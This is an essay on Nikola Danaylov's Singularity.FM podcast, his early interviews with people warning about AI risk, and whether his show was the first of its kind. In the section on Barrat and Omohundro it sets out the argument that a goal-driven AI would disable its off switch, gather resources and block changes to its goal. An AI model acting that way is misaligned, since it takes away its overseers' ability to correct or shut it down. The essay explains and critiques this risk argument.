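# Nikola Danaylov and Singularity.FM: early interviews on AI risk, and the show's place among AI podcasts

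## Who Danaylov is and what kind of show he makes

Nikola Danaylov, who often goes by "Socrates", is a Bulgarian-born futurist, writer and public speaker living in Toronto. Since June 2010 he has hosted a podcast of long interviews about technology and the human future, first called Singularity 1 on 1 and now Singularity.FM. His guests have been inventors, philosophers, novelists and computer scientists, including several people who were warning about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in the early 2010s. He also runs Singularity Weblog, where he publishes the episodes and his essays.

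The show takes its name from the technological singularity, a hypothesised point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or strange to predict. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In his version, which he discussed on public radio that October in WBUR's *Rise of the Machines* (2005), computers will far outstrip human intelligence within a few decades, and people will then merge with them.

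Many of Danaylov's guests support or oppose transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Others discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, or AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. These ideas often come up together but do not depend on one another. A transhumanist may think the singularity is a fantasy, and someone can worry about AI risk without wanting to live forever.

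Danaylov traces his interest to two books he read in 2006: Kurzweil's and *Accelerando*, a novel by the British science-fiction writer Charlie Stross. In *The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison* (2026), he says they are in a sense the same book, written once as non-fiction and once as fiction, and that it was the story, not the graphs, that changed his life.

Danaylov served in the Bulgarian army, where he got the nickname Socrates, originally as an insult. He later studied drone warfare in North America, which is how he came across the singularity, he told the host Ryan O'Shea in Future Grind's *Conversations with the Future with Nikola Danaylov*. The biography on Singularity Weblog lists a degree in political science, philosophy and economics from the University of Toronto and a master's in political science from York University, where his thesis was titled *Hacking Destiny: Critical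 Security at the Intersection of Human and Machine Intelligence*. By his own account, he then sent out 300 résumés, failed one interview and started a website. In 2011 Singularity University, a school for emerging technologies at NASA's Ames research centre in California, accepted him into its graduate programme.

Nearly all of this comes from Danaylov himself, including the material from the Future Grind episode, but all of it is plausible. None of his degrees is in a technical field. In *Deconstructing Socrates and the Future of Singularity 1on1* (2016), he listed a lack of domain knowledge among the things he had to overcome before he could begin.

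The first episode, published on 27 June 2010, was an interview with James Harvey, an Australian who had written a book called *Singularia*. In his notes in *James Harvey* (2010), Danaylov wrote that he did not accept all of Harvey's arguments but felt a deep connection to him and hoped one day to call him a friend. He planned many more such interviews, with the best people he could get, to start a discussion about the singularity. According to his current biography, he has been interviewing "since 2009", but that year better fits the website, whose copyright notice begins then, than the podcast.

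He was still using the show's old name in September 2016 but had switched to the current one by the end of January 2017. That month he also published *Conversations with the Future* (2017), a 502-page paperback, through CreateSpace, a self-publishing service. It contains interviews from the show, shortened and edited for print. Its subtitle refers to 21 visions for the 21st century, but Danaylov (2017) counts 20 visionaries in the introduction.

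He explains there why he left "singularity" out of the title. He compares the concept to coloured glasses or a camera lens of fixed focal length, which are useful now and then as long as one can take them off. He credits the novelist Karl Schroeder, whom he has interviewed, with the advice to treat the singularity as one lens among many. So within seven years he had decided that the word was too narrow for what he was doing, although his show was named after it.

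### Format, subjects and funding

Danaylov normally talks with one guest for an hour or more. He has described this as an "anti-TED-type format", in contrast to the short, rehearsed talks at TED conferences. The podcast directory Play Podcasts lists a median episode length of one hour, with most episodes between 46 minutes and 1 hour 27. Those figures understate the length of the interviews because the feed also includes short essays that Danaylov reads aloud, some only four minutes long. The 13 interviews he released from December 2024 to May 2026 all ran longer than an hour and a quarter. His conversations with the historian Ada Palmer and the writer Donald Robertson each lasted about three hours.

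Danaylov's list of the show's subjects, in Singularity Weblog's *Singularity Podcast*, includes the singularity, transhumanism, AI, life extension, genetics, robotics, nanotechnology, synthetic biology, cryptocurrencies and ethics. The range was already broad in the first 33 entries of the *Singularity Podcast* archive, which include two interviews with Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to defeat ageing, and two with Kevin Warwick, an engineer known for putting electronics into his own body. Other early guests include an astronaut, a ghostwriter and the maker of a documentary about Kurzweil.

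Doubters came early too. The technology writer Kevin Kelly appeared as number 12, under the title "Technology Doesn't Want A Singularity", and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, as number 24, called the singularity a religion for geeks. Stross was next. Kurzweil, the other writer who had started Danaylov off, was number 73. Later guests include Vitalik Buterin on Ethereum, the cryptocurrency platform he co-founded, and the logician Graham Priest on whether some contradictions are true. A listener named Ryan Hodges noticed so many experts contradicting one another that he suggested The Plurality as a better name for the show. Danaylov reprints his letter among the testimonials on Singularity Weblog.

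Danaylov charges nothing for the episodes. In his appeal for donations on Singularity Weblog, he writes that he runs no advertisements, does not rely on major sponsors, and has blogged and podcasted full-time for 13 years. Listeners can make one-time or monthly donations, including in cryptocurrency or through the membership site Patreon. He also works as a paid speaker and consultant. His biography says he gives away all of his work, which is a slight exaggeration, since the book had a list price of $24.95 and a course of eight online lectures that he co-taught in 2026 cost 100 euros.

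Danaylov's episodes are free, and he has twice turned to crowdfunding to pay for making them. He announced the first campaign in *Singularity 1on1 Launches Crowd-Funding Campaign* (2012). For the second, in August 2016, he published the appeal *Make or Break the Singularity 1on1* (2016), warning that he would probably have to stop altogether if he raised less than $50,000. That sum would keep an audio-only show going, while $100,000 would let him keep travelling to film guests in person. At $200,000 he promised a three-camera set-up and the release of his back catalogue, some 250 hours of video, for anyone to reuse. Raising $300,000 would pay for several more years of interviews anywhere in the world.

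The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that listed Danaylov as an affiliated scholar, passed the appeal on to its readers (IEET, 2016). It is unclear how much he raised, but the show continued.

### How large the show is

Danaylov's numbered archive had reached 333 episodes by August 2026, and he has since added an interview with the futurist Julia Lampert. Podcast directories list slightly different totals: 329 on the app Castbox in March 2026 and 332 on Play Podcasts in May. A second feed on Play Podcasts had 335 in June. That feed starts in 2015 and has 183 episodes from that year, most likely because Danaylov moved his back catalogue to a new host then. In the older feed, his busiest year was 2013, with 47 episodes. He now releases about one a month.

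These totals include items that are not interviews. Judging by their titles, 12 of the 50 most recent entries in the numbered archive are essays, a keynote speech, a contest pitch, chapters of a book Danaylov was writing, and an interview he gave to somebody else. The older part of the archive also has such items. Number 79 on Singularity Weblog, for example, is his appearance on another podcast.

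His site offers "over 300" long conversations, which could be right. Subtracting the 12 later entries that aren't interviews from the total of 333 leaves 321, so the figure holds if no more than about 20 of the first 283 entries are something other than interviews. Elsewhere on the site he makes the stronger claim that he has interviewed over 300 people, which looks doubtful because some guests have returned. De Grey, Warwick, the futurist John Smart and the AI entrepreneur Jad Tarifi have each appeared at least twice, and Palmer three times.

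The size of the audience is much harder to establish. Danaylov gave his fullest figures in the 2016 appeal, where he reported 4 million views on YouTube and iTunes over six years and a reach of well over 100,000 people a month. He had made 200 episodes by then, so the average was about 20,000 views each, a respectable number for a one-man show on a specialist subject. But he was asking for money at the time, and no outside count confirms his figures.

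Outside figures for the show's audience are partial. Its *Singularity.FM* page on Castbox, one podcast app among many, listed 3,927 subscribers and 40,329 plays in March 2026, or a little over 120 plays per episode. Rephonic's *Singularity.FM*, a directory page whose newest listed episode dates from March 2026, gives an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 from 334 ratings and ranks the show at number 138 in Apple's technology chart for France. Rephonic sells its listener estimates and does not publish them. As of August 2026, Danaylov says his newsletter has over 3,000 subscribers.

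YouTube is the largest gap, since Danaylov films most of his interviews and many people presumably watch them there. None of these directories publicly gives a current subscriber or view count for his channel, and the only figure on his own site is 14,960 subscribers, mentioned in an undated fan letter. The current size of Singularity.FM's audience is therefore unknown. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, complimented Danaylov by calling him "the Larry King of the Singularity", after the American television interviewer, but the nickname doesn't indicate how many people follow the show.

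### Whether it was the first singularity podcast

Danaylov bills Singularity.FM as the world's first podcast dedicated to AI and the technological singularity. In his biography, the claim becomes "first and most influential" and also covers the future of humanity. The directories repeat a version of the claim, but they are reprinting his own description, so they are not independent support. At the outset, in June 2010, he wrote only that this was *his* first singularity podcast.

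Several people had been broadcasting on related subjects for years by then. The earliest was James Hughes, who presented Changesurfer Radio on Saturday afternoons on WHUS, an FM station in Storrs, Connecticut. It is uncertain when the programme began, but it was well under way by September 2000. In the email *Bostrom on Changesurfer Radio* (2000), Hughes announced an interview with Nick Bostrom, a young Swedish philosopher who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later became one of the best-known writers on AI risk. In another email that December, Hughes (2000) called the programme "my transhumanist radio show".

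Changesurfer Radio was a podcast only in a loose sense of the word, which did not yet exist. Hughes put past programmes online as streaming audio. When a listener asked for a file of an interview with the novelist David Brin and promised not to share it, Hughes (2000) told him where to download it and urged him to share it, since that was why he had recorded it. The show had no subscription feed to deliver new episodes automatically, but it offered transhumanist interviews for download ten years before Danaylov's show did.

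Stephen Euin Cobb, an author and self-described transhumanist, hosted The Future And You. In *The 8th Anniversary Episode*, Cobb (2013) recalled releasing the first episode on 15 December 2005, which was four and a half years before Danaylov began. In Metacast's *December 17, 2008 Episode* (2008), a guest discussed his expectations for the singularity and AI. *October 14, 2009 Episode* (2009) is mostly about the singularity, AI and that month's Singularity Summit in New York, and includes interviews with two speakers and two audience members. One of those speakers, de Grey, later became Danaylov's sixth guest.

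FastForward Radio is almost as old. Phil Bowermaster and Stephen Gordon made it for their blog, The Speculist. Its starting date is uncertain, but they were already interviewing de Grey in the summer of 2006, according to Fight Aging!'s *Fast Forward Radio Interview With Aubrey de Grey* (2006). They later renamed it, and on the site of its successor, The World Transformed, they say they have made more than 400 podcasts about the future, which is more than Danaylov has made. Danaylov gave Bowermaster and Gordon an interview, which he posted himself as *FastForward Radio by The Speculist Puts Socrates In The Spot* (2012). It is number 79 in his archive.

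Luke Muehlhauser's podcast, Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot, is a weaker rival to Danaylov's show than Muehlhauser's later career suggests. He went on to run the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. His podcast started on 6 January 2009, well before Danaylov's, but it was about Christianity and atheism. The episode list in Ubook's *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot* shows that it opened with an interview on God and physics. In August 2010, a reviewer in Secular Frontier's *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot* (2010) still recommended it for philosophy of religion and metaethics.

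Single recordings go back even further. IT Conversations, an early podcast publisher, released a talk by Kurzweil from a 2005 conference, as Press and Appearances' *Podcasts* (2005) noted that September. Danaylov was therefore not the first person to podcast about the singularity or to run a podcast on transhumanism or the human future. Cobb has a better claim to both firsts, and Hughes has a better claim than Cobb if his downloadable radio programmes count as podcasts.

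Danaylov may be right in a narrower sense. Cobb, Bowermaster and Gordon made general programmes about the future that covered the singularity among other topics, whereas Danaylov put the word in his title and made it the stated subject of the series. None of the four older shows did that, and no other earlier show is known to have done so. Still, "dedicated" is a strong word for the series, which had covered synthetic biology by its fifteenth episode and featured a ghostwriter by its seventeenth.

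## Interviews with people who warned about AI, 2010 to 2014

Danaylov covered AI risk in his second episode, three days after his first. By the end of May 2014 he had interviewed at least seven people who thought advanced AI could be catastrophic or who studied the question professionally. His posts about these interviews list the topics, sometimes with a favourite quotation, but include no transcripts. The guests' arguments are easier to follow in what they and their colleagues said elsewhere, often in the same years.

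### The Singularity Institute, 2010 and 2012

Michael Anissimov was media director of the Singularity Institute and a fundraiser for another nonprofit, the Lifeboat Foundation. Danaylov posted their conversation on 30 June 2010 as *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise*. Danaylov was a beginner, and wrote that he still had a long way to go as an interviewer but that luckily Anissimov was eloquent enough for both of them. According to Danaylov's notes, Anissimov talked about how much technology could improve human life, the Singularity Summit that August, and his belief that the singularity was the biggest challenge facing humanity. The notes don't include his reasons for that belief, and they contain little about how AI might do harm.

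The second guest from the institute, Luke Muehlhauser, was much blunter. Muehlhauser, the host of the podcast on atheism, had become the institute's executive director by the time Danaylov posted *Luke Muehlhauser* (2012) on 16 January. They talked for 56 minutes, partly about Muehlhauser's childhood as a pastor's son in Minnesota and his lack of a university degree. Danaylov's favourite quotation began, "Superhuman AI is coming this century. By default, it will be disastrous for humanity." Muehlhauser then asked listeners to donate or, if they were researchers, to help with problems in mathematics, decision theory and cognitive science.

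Muehlhauser used "by default" to mean that disaster was the likely result if people built superhuman AI without solving certain problems first. He did not think disaster was certain, or he would not have been asking for help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, explained the reasoning at more length in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a later Scientific American interview with the science journalist John Horgan.

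Suppose programmers build an AI that can take over their work of making it smarter. It makes an improvement of size δ to itself, which makes it smart enough to find further improvements of size kδ, then k²δ, and so on. If k stays below 1, the improvements shrink toward zero. With k at 0.5, all the later improvements together only equal the first. If k stays above 1 for long enough, the improvements become very large. With k at 1.5, the tenth improvement after the first is about 58 times as large as the first. The mathematician I. J. Good called this rapid growth an intelligence explosion.

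Nobody knew what k would be. Yudkowsky argued that it could well be above 1, because chess programs had kept improving after they passed human players and evolution had produced human intelligence without a vastly larger brain than a chimpanzee's. Both points count against the idea that progress must stall at the human level. But neither is an example of the feedback Yudkowsky predicted, because people were improving the chess programs, and humans getting smarter did not make evolution work better.

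An intelligence explosion would not be a disaster if the resulting AI had the same goals as people. Yudkowsky thought it wouldn't have them unless someone did the hard work of giving it those goals, and that the people building AI might have little immediate incentive to do that work. He also said he could be wrong if there was no explosion, if engineers' methods for controlling weaker AIs also worked on stronger ones, or if any sufficiently advanced mind turned out to be nice. If any of these is true, Muehlhauser's "by default" is much too strong. In 2012 no AI was capable enough to test these possibilities on.

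### De Garis and a war over AI

Hugo de Garis predicted a different kind of catastrophe. He directed the Artificial Brain Lab at Xiamen University in China until he retired in 2010. Danaylov had long wanted him on the show, and they spoke over Skype for 90 minutes. Singularity Weblog (2012) uploaded the video to YouTube on 26 June, and Danaylov published his post, *Hugo de Garis on AI* (2012), the next day.

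De Garis calls godlike, massively intelligent machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He told Vice that a grain of sand in which every atom acted as a switch would have something like a billion times the computing ability of a human brain, and that adding it to a baby's brain would turn the child from a human into an artilect.

He expects humanity to split over whether to allow artilects. "Cosmists" want to build them, "Cyborgists" want to become them, and "Terrans" oppose both because they will not accept the risk of human extinction. According to the abstract reprinted in Future Timeline's *Are we building Gods or Terminators?* (2012), the two sides will fight a war late this century that kills billions.

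In this scenario, the Terrans start fighting over the risk alone, so it hardly matters whether artilects would be hostile. De Garis's forecast is therefore independent of Muehlhauser's, but it relies on considerably more assumptions. Artilects must be possible, the public must see them coming, and people must split into armed camps instead of, for example, agreeing on a treaty. De Garis describes this vividly but offers little evidence that it will happen.

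### Barrat, Omohundro and danger without malice

Danaylov interviewed the economist Robin Hanson twice in February 2013 and Roman Yampolskiy that August. On 1 October he posted *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (2013), a 70-minute conversation with a television documentary maker who had written *Our Final Invention*, a book about the dangers of AI. Danaylov had read an advance copy and called it by far the most thoroughly researched book he had read against *The Singularity Is Near*.

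Barrat used to be an optimist. In 2000 he interviewed Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke for a film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Barrat (2016) recalls, in a note also titled *Our Final Invention*, that Kurzweil and Brooks were relaxed about sharing the planet with intelligent machines. Clarke thought it was only a matter of time before machines dominated mankind. "If you are analytical about [AI], you don't just get the rosy picture," Barrat told Danaylov. The quotation, one of the few passages from the recording to appear in print, is in 33rd Square's *James Barrat on Our Final Invention* (2013).

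He gave the argument in Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*. Machines already beat people at chess, navigation and many other tasks, and eventually they will be better at AI research too. They will then improve themselves quickly while pursuing whatever goals their makers gave them, such as playing chess or picking stocks. Almost any goal takes resources, and an unplugged machine will not achieve its goal. So the machines will try to get resources and avoid being unplugged, even if nobody programmed them to do either.

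Barrat credits this part of the argument to several earlier thinkers, among them Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor with a doctorate in physics. Danaylov interviewed Omohundro for an hour and posted the interview, *Steve Omohundro* (2014), on 30 January 2014. Omohundro had already spoken about the work at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 9 September 2007. In that talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he explained that he meant "nature" as in "human nature". In a second talk that autumn, Self-Aware Systems' *Self-Improving AI* (2007), he described a self-improving system as one that understands its own behaviour at a very deep level, and gave 2030 as the date by which people expected such systems.

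Omohundro calls these tendencies "AI drives", and a small calculation shows where they come from. A machine whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible might estimate that it will win 1,000 games this year if it keeps running, but that there is a 10% chance its owner will switch it off before the first game. Its expected total is therefore 900. If disabling the switch would use computing time worth 20 games, doing so would raise the expected total to 980. The machine would therefore disable the switch to win more games, without any fear of dying or hostility toward its owner.

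By the same reasoning, the machine would acquire more computers if they would help it win. It would also stop anyone from changing its goal to draughts, because it would then win no games of chess. A Scientific American review of Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* gives an extreme version of the example, in which an AI converts the galaxy into a supercomputer for calculating chess moves.

This is a good argument, but it applies only to an AI that has a fixed goal, plans far ahead, and knows enough about the world to realise that it has an off switch. An ordinary chess program has a fixed goal, but it merely picks a move and doesn't meet the other two conditions in any useful sense, so nobody needs to worry about it. A machine could also have a goal that gives it no reason to touch the switch, but someone would have to write that goal correctly before the machine was powerful enough to resist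 corrections. Muehlhauser wanted researchers to work on that sort of problem.

Barrat also sometimes suggested that AI could be malicious. He warned Smithsonian's readers of "super-intelligent psychopaths", although in the same interview he said that machines lack our biological basis for aggression. He used that difference more convincingly against Kurzweil, who hopes that people will stay safe by merging with AI. Barrat replied that humans aren't reliably safe to begin with, and that greater intelligence could make them more aggressive.

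In his interview with Danaylov, he compared AI to ballistic missiles rather than video games, and called true intelligence an inherently unpredictable "black box". He accepted most of Kurzweil's timeline. 33rd Square also reports his suspicion that American intelligence agencies were "probably" already using DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop AI for military purposes.

Barrat wanted AI developers to hold a conference like the one at Asilomar in California in the 1970s, where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA. He also proposed a partnership between governments and companies, modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Scientific American reviewer, an unpaid adviser to MIRI who admitted having some incentive to be kind, still found the book "quite weak" on solutions and counted only about half a chapter on them.

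Omohundro discussed a more technical plan with Danaylov, which he called "scaffolding". Engineers would first build a limited AI that they could prove safe, then use it to help design a more capable one, also proven safe, and repeat the process. On his website, Omohundro (2011) listed many jobs for the early systems, including developing safer computer hardware, a global "immune system" against accidents and malicious AI, and careful models of human values for designing the goals of later systems.

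A proof only shows that a system meets its specification. If the specification leaves out something people care about, each new system can inherit the omission even if its proof is valid. Barrat pointed out that moral norms vary between cultures and change over time, which makes them very hard to program. Scaffolding might still help with reliability and security, where requirements are easier to specify.

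### Armstrong, and two missing guests

Danaylov posted *Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with a mathematician turned research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, on 27 May 2014. Bostrom directed the institute, a research centre at Oxford. One of Armstrong's projects at the time was to find ways of giving an AI humanity's values even though humans have only partly defined them. Danaylov asked him how anyone can know whether an AI is safe, and why expert opinion was "all over the map".

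Armstrong was the most cheerful of the people who worried about AI. He thought the future would probably be wonderful as long as humanity didn't "get whacked by the existential risks", meaning threats to its survival or its long-term prospects. Expecting a wonderful future is also a reason to worry about these risks, because there is more to lose.

In IEET's republished version of the post, Danaylov, writing as Socrates, lists two earlier interviews with Armstrong's colleague Anders Sandberg. He had therefore spoken to two of Bostrom's researchers and two of Yudkowsky's colleagues, but apparently never to Bostrom or Yudkowsky. At least 332 of the 333 episode titles on Singularity Weblog mention neither man. It is unclear whether Danaylov invited them. Their apparent absence is a large gap in an archive on this subject, because they did more than any of his guests to develop the case for worrying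 about AI.

AI risk was also a small part of the show. Armstrong's interview was number 147, and the interviews with him, Sandberg, Yampolskiy and the five others make up nine of the entries up to then, or about 6%. A few more guests probably discussed it. The economist James Miller, for example, appeared in March 2013 to talk about a book whose subtitle includes the phrase "more dangerous world".

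### What the sceptics said

Horgan, who has called the singularity an escapist and pseudoscientific fantasy, was Danaylov's eighth guest. Lanier followed on 12 May 2011. In *Jaron Lanier* (2011), Danaylov disagrees with Lanier's description of the singularity as a religion for geeks. He found Lanier's reasoning less sound in conversation than in print, but thought his own poor questions might be to blame.

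Lanier had made a similar case in the New York Times the previous August, in an op-ed quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity* (2010). He argued that people see machines and themselves more clearly when they think of computers as passive tools. He also wrote that computer scientists are as terrified of death as anyone else, and that this helps explain the allure of Singularity University.

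This may well be true of people who hope to live forever. It explains Muehlhauser less convincingly, since he was predicting a disaster, although religions have predicted disasters too. Believers' motives don't determine whether a machine can improve itself. Yudkowsky made this point to Horgan by saying that it may be childish to believe in goblins in a closet, but the way to find out whether they are there is to open the door. Muehlhauser had also discussed the "religion for geeks" charge with Danaylov, eight months after Lanier's episode.

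Danaylov pursued the novelist Cory Doctorow for over two years before interviewing him in *Cory Doctorow on AI*, posted on 11 September 2012. Doctorow called the singularity a "progressive apocalypse", presumably meaning an end of the world for people who believe in progress. He and Stross had just written a comic novel on the theme, *The Rapture of the Nerds*. But Doctorow wanted to talk about a more immediate danger. He said governments were regulating the internet as if it were a glorified video-on-demand service, when people were coming to depend on it for everything.

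Noam Chomsky made the most direct technical objection. His interview, *Noam Chomsky on AI* (2013), appeared on 5 October 2013, four days after Barrat's. It lasted only half an hour. Danaylov says it started late, he was nervous throughout, and he messed up some of his questions.

Chomsky regarded the chess computer Deep Blue and the quiz-playing system Watson as little more than publicity. He told Danaylov that a program is a theory written in a notation a machine can execute, and that it should be judged like any other theory, by whether it gives insight. He thought that existing programs gave none, and that we were "eons away" from a theory of being smart.

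That is a reasonable standard for a science of the mind, but it is a poor way to predict what engineers can build. Chomsky assumed that people would have to understand intelligence before they could produce it. Barrat feared that they would produce it first, which is why he called it a black box. Engineers have since built very capable AI systems without a theory of intelligence, so Barrat was closer to right on this point, though that doesn't show he was right about the drives.

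### How early the interviews were

Danaylov was early, but others had featured the same people and ideas before him. Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky on the video site Bloggingheads.tv in 2008. By Horgan's own account, the interview went badly because he took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. Oxford University's podcast service, Oxford Podcasts, released an interview with Bostrom on global catastrophic risks on 31 August 2008, almost two years before Danaylov's first episode.

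Larger news organisations took up the subject soon after Danaylov. WSJ Live, the Wall Street Journal's video service, interviewed Muehlhauser at the 2012 Singularity Summit about efforts to create superhuman computers. IEET posted the video as *Artificial Intelligence* (2012) on 8 November, less than ten months after Danaylov's interview with him. Barrat's book drew the attention of Smithsonian and Matt Miller, a radio host who admitted in KCRW's *Our Final Invention?* that he had become obsessed with runaway AI. Miller assured listeners that the people who worried about it were not cranks, and named the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had helped launch a centre at Cambridge to study existential risks.

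Even so, this was a fringe subject. The Scientific American reviewer wrote that AGI was "essentially never in the news" and that most AI researchers didn't worry about it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which brought the argument to a much wider public, came out in the summer of 2014, a few weeks after Armstrong's episode. De Garis had told Danaylov's audience that Hollywood would make the issue mainstream by that year, and he was about right on the timing.

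All six main interviews, from Anissimov to Armstrong, came before Bostrom's book. The phrase "before mainstream attention" fits the first three, but applies more loosely to the rest because a national newspaper was also covering the subject by the end of 2012.

### Where the interviews travelled

Other websites picked up several of these episodes within days or weeks. Doctorow posted his interview on the group blog Boing Boing the next day, in *Interview with the Singularity Weblog* (2012), and IEET carried it on 21 September as *The Singularity Is A Progressive Apocalypse* (2012). Future Timeline ran the de Garis interview that same week. The technology blog 33rd Square covered Barrat's episode a day after it appeared and Chomsky's after three days, in *Noam Chomsky Calls The Singularity Science Fiction* (2013). ZComm, a left-wing political site, also carried the Chomsky interview. The novelist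 Karl Schroeder linked to his own interview in *Me on Singularity Weblog*, warning that he had covered so much ground that much of it "may sound like gibberish".

So the interviews reached people beyond Danaylov's regular audience, but it is unclear how many. Most of these posts reproduce his notes almost word for word. Some publishers also had ties to him, as IEET did, or to the guest, as Boing Boing did to Doctorow, who was a co-editor. The write-up of the Barrat interview is the best evidence that someone elsewhere had listened closely, since it quotes remarks by Barrat that are not in Danaylov's post.

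It is harder still to find anyone whose mind the interviews changed. Outside Danaylov's own site, no one is known to have credited any of his interviews from these years the way the novelist Rob Reid credited Barrat's book. Introducing his own podcast interview with Barrat in Boing Boing (2017), Reid called *Our Final Invention* the "gateway drug" that got him thinking about the risks of superintelligent AI.

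## How opinions in the archive changed, 2015 to 2026

Danaylov's archive spans the years in which AI went from a fringe subject to front-page news, but it is a poor record of experts changing their minds. Danaylov chose the guests, rarely asked two of them the same questions, and publishes lists of topics instead of transcripts. In a 2026 interview, Philosophy Portal's *The Technological Singularity as Story*, he also said that he had recorded five or six interviews and decided not to release them.

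The mix of opinions in the archive depends most on the choice of guests. In June 2015 Danaylov posted *Nikola Danaylov on Review the Future Podcast*, in which the hosts Ted Kupper and Jon Perry asked him what he had learned from interviewing 170 experts. According to their summary, the experts had reached no consensus on the singularity, but their opinions clustered, partly by discipline. Suppose that 80% of computer scientists and 20% of philosophers expect a singularity. If Danaylov interviews eight computer scientists and two philosophers one year, about 68% of his guests will expect it. If he interviews two computer scientists and eight philosophers the next year, about 32% will, even though nobody has changed their mind.

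The guests listed on Singularity Weblog for 2019 and 2020 include Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, Cathy O'Neil on big data and democracy, Ann Cavoukian on privacy, and Renée Cummings on AI and racism. They worry mainly about technology that people already use. Their appearance shows that Danaylov's interests had broadened, but it isn't evidence that Muehlhauser or de Garis had stopped worrying about superhuman machines.

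### Yampolskiy and Rushkoff, asked again

Guests who returned are better evidence of how opinions changed, and Roman Yampolskiy returned twice. Danaylov first brought him on in August 2013 to add some balance, because Yampolskiy stressed the perils of technology as much as its promise. The title of *Roman Yampolskiy* (2013) continues "Every Technology Has Both Negative and Positive Effects!" They discussed Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, de Garis's predicted war over artilects, and whether the singularity would have a "soft" (gradual) or "hard" (sudden) take-off.

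Two years later, Yampolskiy sounded more alarmed. *Roman Yampolskiy on Artificial Superintelligence* (2015) covers slowing the path to the singularity and why AGI research is unethical. He also thought it misguided to give robots rights or to try to make machines ethical. In the third interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), he said that progress could at best make AI "safer", not "safe". He and Danaylov discussed whether AI might cause an event like the September 11 attacks, and the need for an AI emergency task force.

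A system can become much safer without being safe. If it has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it has a 63% chance of causing at least one within a century. Engineers who cut the yearly risk to 0.1% have made it ten times safer, but the risk over the century is still almost 10%. In 2024 Yampolskiy compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. The arithmetic alone doesn't prove that such control is impossible. If engineers could halve the yearly risk every year, starting from 1%, the total risk would never exceed 2%, so Yampolskiy needs a further reason to think they can't keep doing that.

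He may have grown steadily more pessimistic, but the change may be smaller than it looks. The 2013 title is a remark almost anyone could make about technology, and he was already a visiting fellow at MIRI, so he might have called AGI research unethical then if Danaylov had asked. His positions in 2018 and 2024 are also close, since someone who thinks AI can only ever be safer has already given up on perfect safety.

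Douglas Rushkoff, who writes about media and technology, was among Danaylov's earliest guests. The one-sentence notes for *Douglas Rushkoff* (2010) mention his book *Program or Be Programmed*, social networking and the singularity. The book explains his view better, and P2P Foundation's *Douglas Rushkoff About Program or Be Programmed* quotes a description of it from a talk he gave at Google that November. He thought it was pointless to debate whether the internet was good or bad, because it was already everywhere. People had to choose between directing technology and being directed by it and by those who had mastered it.

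Danaylov interviewed Douglas Rushkoff again in *Media Theorist Douglas Rushkoff on Team Human* (2019), saying he wanted to see how Rushkoff's thoughts on the singularity and transhumanism had evolved. Rushkoff now called the singularity an industrial-age fantasy of solving our problems and talked about a "deeply embedded anti-human agenda". In a CalArts profile from the same year, *I'm Douglas Rushkoff and I'm with Team Human*, he argued that technology uses people more than people use technology.

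Rushkoff asked the same question both times but was gloomier about the answer in 2019. It is unclear whether his opinion of the singularity itself changed, because Danaylov's notes from 2010 don't include it. He had not become more impressed by AI by July 2024, when the host of the Machines Like Us episode *Douglas Rushkoff Doesn't Want to Talk About AI* found him unenthusiastic about the subject and unconvinced that generative AI was a ground-shifting technology.

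Danaylov had a similar opportunity with John Smart. According to Singularity Weblog, their second interview covered the biggest changes in technology since the first. A list of what Smart had got right and wrong would have been more useful here.

### Tallinn, Tegmark and Russell

From 2016 Danaylov interviewed several prominent people who took AI risk seriously. In *Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on AI and the Singularity* (17 April 2016), he and Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, compared the downsides of AI with those of all-out nuclear war and discussed humanity's chances of surviving the singularity. Tallinn also explained how AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go, differed from Deep Blue and Watson. This was a reply of sorts to Chomsky, who had dismissed Deep Blue and Watson. AlphaGo had learned much of its skill by playing against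 itself, so its makers didn't have to understand Go well enough to program that skill themselves.

When Tallinn first appeared on the show, Danaylov noted that he had already spent ten years promoting and funding work on existential risks. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Tallinn at Effective Altruism Global in 2018, recalled hearing him at a Singularity Summit eight years earlier. Danaylov could have had much the same conversation with Tallinn in 2010. The next guest in the numbered archive on Singularity Weblog was Richard Jones, who had written a book calling technological transcendence a delusion, so the invitation to Tallinn doesn't mark a change in Danaylov's views either.

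The MIT physicist Max Tegmark followed on 15 June 2018, in an episode subtitled "What We Do Makes a Difference". He and Danaylov discussed Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, nuclear war, technological unemployment and whether the future is inevitable, according to the post, which also appears on the page for Danaylov's *Chapter 11* (2021). Tegmark uses "Life 3.0" to mean life that can redesign its own hardware and software. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded with Tallinn and others, and he says its purpose is to develop both technology and the wisdom to use it well.

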